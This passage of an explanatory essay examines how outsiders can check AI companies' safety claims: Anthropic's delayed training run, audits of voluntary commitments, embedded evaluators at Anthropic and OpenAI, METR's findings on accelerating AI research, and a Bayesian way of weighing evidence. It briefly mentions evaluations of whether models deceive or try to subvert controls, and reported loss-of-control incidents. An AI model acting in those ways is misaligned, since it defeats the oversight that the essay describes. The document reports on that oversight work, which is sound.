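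Anthropic described the delay as a business risk before the share sale and as an achievement after it had sold its shares at $83 each. That order is also odd if it wanted to use safety to sell shares. The share price still mattered to its staff and early investors, who had to wait to sell. National Law Review counts about 23 dates or events that could release their shares.

News outlets gave widely different figures for the market's reaction on 30 November because they measured it at different times of day. *Anthropic hits pause on the release of its next AI model* (Nolan, 2026) reported a rise of about 7% at the opening. Profile reported 11.38%, to $102.34, at 1:04 p.m. in New York. WPXI's *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns*, an Associated Press story, reported 15.9%, to $106.45, at the close. The last two figures are consistent, since both imply a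 starting price of $91.88.

Tech Trenches concludes from the rise at the opening that investors did not see six weeks as a cost. But other events could have affected the price. MSCI was adding Anthropic to its stock indexes at that day's close, so funds that copy those indexes had to buy, which may explain some of the afternoon's gain. Over the weekend there had also been rumours, which Anthropic had not confirmed, that it had found a way to use AI against encryption. The shares were already swinging widely before Amodei published his essay, having fallen to $73.85 on 25 November and then risen by 24%.

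The blog's two main arguments also conflict. The share price on 30 November could show what investors thought the delay would cost only if the delay was at least partly new. If it was the same delay as in the prospectus, investors had known about it for five weeks. The hold on releases, the waiting period, the staff moves and a proposal for laws that would bind Anthropic's competitors were certainly new that day, and a rise in the share price could reflect any of them. Anthropic's shares were not yet trading on any exchange when the delay first became public on 26 October.

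## Checking AI companies from outside and inside

Nobody outside Anthropic could confirm that it had moved its training run from November to January. Most of what AI companies say about their own restraint is similarly hard for outsiders to confirm. Anyone can check what a company has published, but the most informative checks usually require the company's permission.

### Lists of contradictions

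ControlAI's *Artificial Guarantees* compares what AI companies say with what they do. One item pairs OpenAI's statement that it was a nonprofit so that it could "stay accountable to humanity as a whole" with Altman telling shareholders that it might become a for-profit company. That was a real change, and readers can look up both statements. Another item pairs Altman's "lights out for all of us" warning with his later view that artificial general intelligence, roughly AI that can do most intellectual work as well as people, will "change the world much less than we think". There, Altman revised a forecast without breaking a promise. ControlAI also pairs the same warning with a third remark, so anyone counting the items would count the warning more than once.

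ControlAI gives no rule for choosing items, and there is no reason for a list of contradictions to include promises that a company kept. The list therefore doesn't show what share of its promises each company broke. If one company makes 200 promises and breaks 10, while another makes 12 and breaks 6, the first looks worse on a list, although it broke 5% of its promises and the second broke half. A company that promises nothing never appears. Such lists are useful for finding statements worth investigating, but not for ranking companies or estimating how often they break their promises.

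### Scored audits

An auditor can avoid this problem by choosing the promises before looking at the conduct. In 2023 the White House obtained eight voluntary commitments from 15 AI companies, and Apple joined them in 2024. Wang, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?*, turned the commitments into 30 yes-or-no questions, such as whether a company has a programme for detecting insider threats. They answered each question for all 16 companies, using only what the companies had published by the end of 2024. Two of the researchers scored every answer separately and agreed on 76%, and the whole group settled the rest by discussion.

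The average score was 53%. OpenAI scored highest, with 83%, and Apple lowest, with 13%. The companies did worst on protecting model weights from theft, where 11 of the 16 scored nothing. Wang and colleagues give the average for this commitment as 17% in their abstract and 22.9% in their results. The lower figure must be closer, because the other five companies each scored at most 67%, so the average could not have exceeded 21%.

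A company got a zero whenever the researchers found too little public evidence, whether it had ignored the commitment or kept it quietly. A company that did everything covered by the 30 questions but published evidence for only 15 would score 50%, the same as a company that did half and published evidence for all of it. Only one of the eight commitments was a promise to publish anything. The zeros are hardest to interpret for weight security, because a company that described its defences in detail might help thieves.

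Some scores are probably too high. The companies averaged 92% on labelling AI-generated images and sound, partly because half of them made no models that generate either and several got the points automatically. Meta got a point for protecting children because it works with two child-safety organisations, although encryption on its platforms prevents the detection of child sexual exploitation.

The first seven companies to sign averaged 69%, compared with 45% for the eight that signed two months later. Early adopters of executive incentive plans were also more likely to carry them out. But the first seven included most of the leading developers, which may have had more to publish. Unlike the study of European banks, the audit also has no comparison group of companies that did not sign, so it cannot show whether signing changed companies' behaviour.

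The Future of Life Institute, which published the 2023 pause letter, grades companies on how they manage risk in general. Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* reports that seven outside reviewers graded nine companies on 37 indicators for the July 2026 edition of the institute's AI Safety Index. Anthropic came first with a C+, OpenAI and Google DeepMind each got a C, and xAI, DeepSeek and Mistral failed.

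Some of these grades may also be lower because companies did not answer the survey that the institute used alongside public sources. None of the three failing companies answered it, but neither did Alibaba, which avoided a failing grade. Mistral objected that the method penalises companies that publish their weights and let customers choose the safety controls. The institute also campaigns against the risks its grades cover, and several of its reviewers share its concerns.

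The reviewers said Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had all weakened or dropped earlier commitments to pause development if their systems approached certain danger thresholds. This finding depends much less on the reviewers' opinions than their other findings do, because anyone can check it by comparing dated versions of each company's policy. The comparison would not show whether any of the four was close to having to pause or had acted in bad faith.

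### Buildings, chips and staff

A company can leave its plans out of a policy document, but it can hardly hide a large data centre, which needs cooling equipment, an electricity supply and building permits. Epoch AI, a research institute, uses satellite images, permits and company statements to estimate how much power such sites can draw. A site that can draw 300 megawatts can run about 200,000 chips if each chip, with its share of the cooling and networking, needs 1.5 kilowatts. That is enough to train a frontier model, but outsiders cannot tell from the estimate what the chips are for.

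The owner of a data centre may not be the company that uses it. SpaceXAI sells computing capacity to Anthropic, so a photograph of a new SpaceXAI building would not show whose models it was for. Contracts and chip orders can show who is paying and when they committed, but companies usually disclose them late or only in part. Job advertisements show what skills a company is looking for, but they would not have revealed that Anthropic was moving more than 100 people to safety and security work in November, because those people already worked there.

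Physical evidence can also fail to show a change in the pace of research. In *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), METR, a nonprofit that evaluates frontier models, estimated that Anthropic was improving its models about twice as fast as it had been before October 2025. METR was confident that faster growth in training compute was not the cause, so someone who only counted Anthropic's chips could have missed the acceleration.

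### Evaluators inside Anthropic

METR could measure the change because Anthropic showed it internal data. Since September, Anthropic and OpenAI have both promised to go further and give embedded evaluators access similar to an employee's.

Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced on 15 October that a METR team had started to receive this access. According to NDTV's *Anthropic Grants Outside Evaluator METR Employee-Level Access In AI Safety Push*, six METR employees have company hardware, office space and roughly the same access to internal systems as Anthropic's own risk assessment teams. They cannot see customer data, legally privileged information or model architecture. Anthropic says it cannot veto METR's findings on risks, incidents and practices. It can require narrow redactions, which METR may dispute in public without revealing what they cover.

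Other evaluators get less access. At the lowest of Anthropic's three levels, they investigate a narrow question and need the company's approval to publish. SecureBio, a biosecurity nonprofit, has this level of access and is reviewing what Anthropic has written about chemical and biological weapons. Earlier that week, Reuters had reported that both Anthropic and OpenAI wanted significant control over what reviewers could publish, though a source said Anthropic had recently become more open.

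Evaluators who depend on a company for money have a reason not to upset it. METR accepts no payment for its risk assessments, although AI companies give it access to their models and free use of them. Anthropic does pay Accenture, a consulting firm whose AI business, Faculty, will also evaluate Anthropic's models. Anthropic says in *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026) that it and Accenture each expect to invest at least $1 billion in this kind of work over five years. Stanciuc notes in *Anthropic is funding its own independent evaluator* (2026) that Anthropic itself said pooled or government funding would be better.

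Anthropic also says that evaluators should not own shares in the company they evaluate. Accenture is large enough to survive without Anthropic's business, but an Accenture team whose budget came mostly from Anthropic might still find it hard to publish unfavourable findings. The company still chooses its evaluators, regardless of who pays them.

### Evaluators inside OpenAI

On 16 November, OpenAI named four assessors in *Our first phase of embedded assessments*: METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) says that six of its staff will spend four months at OpenAI investigating whether models try to subvert the controls on themselves or their successors. Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* says that its staff will spend six weeks reviewing OpenAI's own tests for behaviour such as deception. ITPro's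 *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* reports that METR will examine alignment and monitoring in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run, and that Goodfire will work mainly to benefit OpenAI's researchers.

The assessors can see some unreleased models, source code and training data. But OpenAI can withhold information from Apollo for technical, security or intellectual property reasons, and it chooses which staff Apollo may interview, according to Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026). If other employees approach Apollo's team, the assessors must involve OpenAI before any substantive conversation. Sydney Von Arx, who founded the research group Nightingale, says in Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) that no assessor can read OpenAI's internal Slack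 messages.

Mowshowitz quotes the terms for publication in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*. OpenAI may ask Apollo to redact confidential information, but not simply because a finding is unfavourable. Apollo cannot publish what employees tell it unless OpenAI formally confirms the information or Apollo establishes it independently. If OpenAI refuses to confirm something, Apollo can make the refusal public.

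These terms fall short of the "employee-like access" that Altman promised in September, though a pilot can reasonably start small. OpenAI replied that no standards for embedded evaluation exist yet, that assessors can ask to speak to more staff, and that it expects to deepen the relationships over time.

Apollo's right to describe its limits is still valuable, because if Apollo reports that OpenAI refused to confirm a finding, readers at least know that something is missing. Readers of Eisenhower's statement about "laboratory-type experimentation" had no warning that anything had been left out.

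Time and skill also limit evaluators. After the attack on Hugging Face, two METR staff and a researcher from another nonprofit spent six days in total at OpenAI. They had so much material that they delegated much of the analysis to AI agents, whose judgement they considered significantly worse than human researchers'.

A more basic difficulty, which Cotra (2026) raises in *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, is that companies rarely make standardised safety claims that others could verify, and researchers have no settled way to measure whether a powerful model might try to escape human control. This matters less for checking a pause, because computing logs would show when a training run started even if nobody could say how much safer the delay had made the model.

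### What METR found at Anthropic

METR's assessment lasted from 12 August to 29 October. Sam McCandlish, a co-founder of Anthropic, said in a statement published in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026) that the assessment began before the embedded programme and was separate from it. METR examined test scores for unreleased models, the computing power used in training, staff numbers, spending on AI agents and internal surveys. It also interviewed about 15 key staff.

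Anthropic uses its own version of an Epoch AI index to combine its models' scores on many tests into a single number. Since October 2025 this number had grown 1.9 times as fast as before, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. After considering other evidence, METR judged that Anthropic was improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025. METR would not have been surprised if the true figure were 1.3 or 3 times the earlier rate. It thought AI's help with research probably caused most of the acceleration by October 2026, and it found no clear bottleneck that would stop progress over the next year.

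The estimate could be too high. The index mostly covers tasks whose answers are easy to check, and Anthropic's progress between 2023 and 2025 may have been unusually slow. For example, if the index used to rise by 5 points a year and now rises by 10, the rate of progress has doubled, but if 7 points would have been normal, much of the apparent acceleration is a return to the normal rate. METR also gave reasons the estimate might be too low, such as signs that some growth rates had recently risen again.

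Staff gave much higher figures for their own work. According to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*, those using the best internal model said they were, on average, about 12 times as productive as without AI. METR warned that such reports are hard to interpret. People may write code 12 times faster and still wait just as long for an experiment to finish.

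METR also learned that Anthropic had finished training three models that were still unreleased, one in July, one in August or September, and one in September or October. The last may well have finished after 12 September, when Amodei asked companies to slow down. That would not contradict his essay, which had not asked companies to stop training. METR's work ended a month before Anthropic announced its delay and waiting period, so it cannot show whether those measures slowed anything, but it does provide a baseline. If Anthropic's index was growing just as fast a year later, the measures would look much less significant.

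METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) is more critical of what Anthropic had told the public. METR agreed with Anthropic that the models it had on 15 July posed a low risk of catastrophe, but thought it plausible that they had already crossed the company's early warning threshold. METR compared the public risk report from August with a private version and other internal data. It said the public report "overall understates the level of acceleration", according to KSL's *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, research group says*.

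This is closer to understating a known risk than to a dual track. A low estimate was convenient for Anthropic, because a higher one would have raised the question of whether it had crossed its threshold. But a company trying to deceive the public would be unlikely to give an outside group both versions and then let it publish the criticism. The evidence was also hard to interpret, and METR's staff still disagreed about it after eleven weeks.

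Readers cannot judge this for themselves, because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative. McCandlish accepted that the redactions made METR's work harder to check, but said that publishing the details would give other companies a "roadmap" for going faster. Coe and Vaynman found the same trade-off in arms control. Anthropic's reason is plausible, but the company would also give it if the redacted pages were embarrassing. METR was free to publish its main conclusions and to say where they depended on redacted evidence, but it acknowledged that the public had to rely on its judgement more than was ideal.

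In *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, Mowshowitz supports a suggestion that Congress subpoena Anthropic for the full report. Unlike an evaluator, Congress would not need the company's permission. Courts can also demand documents, as they did from the tobacco companies. In November, California sued OpenAI over what the state's attorney general described as 80 incidents involving a loss of control.

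### Employees who speak

Employees may know about a document that no evaluator would think to request, but they can lose their jobs or their shares for telling outsiders about it. Until 2024 OpenAI asked departing staff to sign agreements not to criticise it, and those who refused risked losing shares they had already earned. It dropped the practice after the terms became public.

The law now protects some disclosures. California's SB 53, passed in 2025, bars developers of frontier models from punishing employees who work on safety risks for reporting a specific and substantial danger of catastrophe, or a violation of the act, to the authorities or to responsible people in the company. It does not give the same protection to someone who sends documents to a journalist. American securities law also protects employees of listed companies who report suspected fraud against shareholders. If someone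 at Anthropic knew that the delay described in the prospectus had never happened, securities law might protect them for reporting it, but it would do little for someone who only thought the company's plans were reckless.

OpenAI's rules for Apollo could discourage employees from speaking even when the law would protect them. An engineer who is not on the approved list cannot discuss anything substantive with the assessors without OpenAI knowing. Engineers with the most damaging information would therefore have the most reason to avoid the assessors.

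### An order for assessing a company

A reviewer should first write down the company's exact words and any conditions attached to them. For example, a reviewer who summarised Amodei's September essay as a promise to stop training would find a contradiction that does not exist.

The next step is to find out when leaders decided on the preparation. A data centre that opens a month after a call for restraint may result from a contract signed two years earlier, just as BP's oil spending in 2020 came partly from projects it had started before its climate pledge. A new order, or a decision to enlarge an old one, is better evidence of what leaders want now.

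The reviewer should then check whether the company disclosed the preparation to the people who relied on its call for restraint. Kennedy told the Senate what he would keep ready, while Musk did not mention his new company when he signed the pause letter. The reviewer should also consider what the company gave up, and whether an insincere company would have given up as much.

It matters how easily a company can reverse both its preparation and its restraint. A chip order that the company can cancel if competitors agree to pause is a safeguard in case they don't, but having to pay for the chips anyway gives the company a reason to use them. Restraint is less reassuring when the company can end it overnight than when ending it would mean forfeiting a deposit.

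Only then should the reviewer compare the five readings.

| Reading | Evidence that would make it more likely |
|---|---|
| Deception | Internal plans to use competitors' restraint to get ahead |
| Hedging | Preparations that the company can cancel and has described to competitors |
| Conditional commitment | A published condition that competitors had not met when the preparation began |
| Change of mind | New information before the preparation began, and a prompt public correction |
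| No single view | Different people approving the statement and the budget without consulting each other |

### How much a piece of evidence should count

The reviewer can weigh each piece of evidence using Bayes' rule, a basic result in probability theory. She starts with the odds of one explanation against another and multiplies them by how many times more likely the evidence would be if the first explanation were true than if the second were.

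Suppose an AI company has called for a pause, and a reviewer thinks deception and hedging are equally likely, so the odds are 1 to 1. Satellite images then show the company building a data centre. If she would expect to see that in 90% of cases of deception and 90% of cases of hedging, she multiplies the odds by 90/90, and they stay at 1 to 1.

She then discovers that the company told the other supporters of the pause it had no plans to expand, although it had already signed the building contract. She estimates that 40% of deceivers would conceal a project this way, but only 10% of hedgers would. Concealment is therefore four times as likely if the company is deceiving, and the odds of deception become 4 to 1. If deception and hedging are the only two possibilities, the probability of deception is now 80%.

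A new data centre usually doesn't help distinguish a company that is hedging from one that is deceiving, because both need one. A company with a growing number of customers would need one even if it had no view about a pause. The data centre would be better evidence of motive if the company had rushed to order it just after asking competitors to stop, or had made it far larger than it needed to serve customers and keep up with competitors.

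Ordinary secrecy should also change the odds of deception very little. Nearly every AI company hides its training methods and schedules, so a company that is hedging would withhold them almost as often as one that is deceiving. Silence about preparations is therefore much weaker evidence of deception than a false denial.

The factor of four is a judgement, and another reviewer might choose two or eight, which would give a probability of 67% or 89%. Later evidence can reduce the odds. If the building contract lets the company cancel cheaply once competitors pause, and such a clause is twice as likely if the company is hedging, the odds fall from 4 to 1 to 2 to 1. Two newspaper stories about the same false denial should count as one piece of evidence, because the second adds almost nothing to the first.

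Leaving out possible explanations can make deception look too likely. Suppose the reviewer gives each of the five readings a 20% chance and, for simplicity, assumes that only one is true. She expects concealment in 40% of cases of deception, 10% of cases of hedging or conditional commitment, and 20% of cases where the company has changed its mind or has no single view. If she finds concealment, she should think deception four times as likely as hedging. But the probability of deception is only 40%, while the other four readings together have a probability of 60%.
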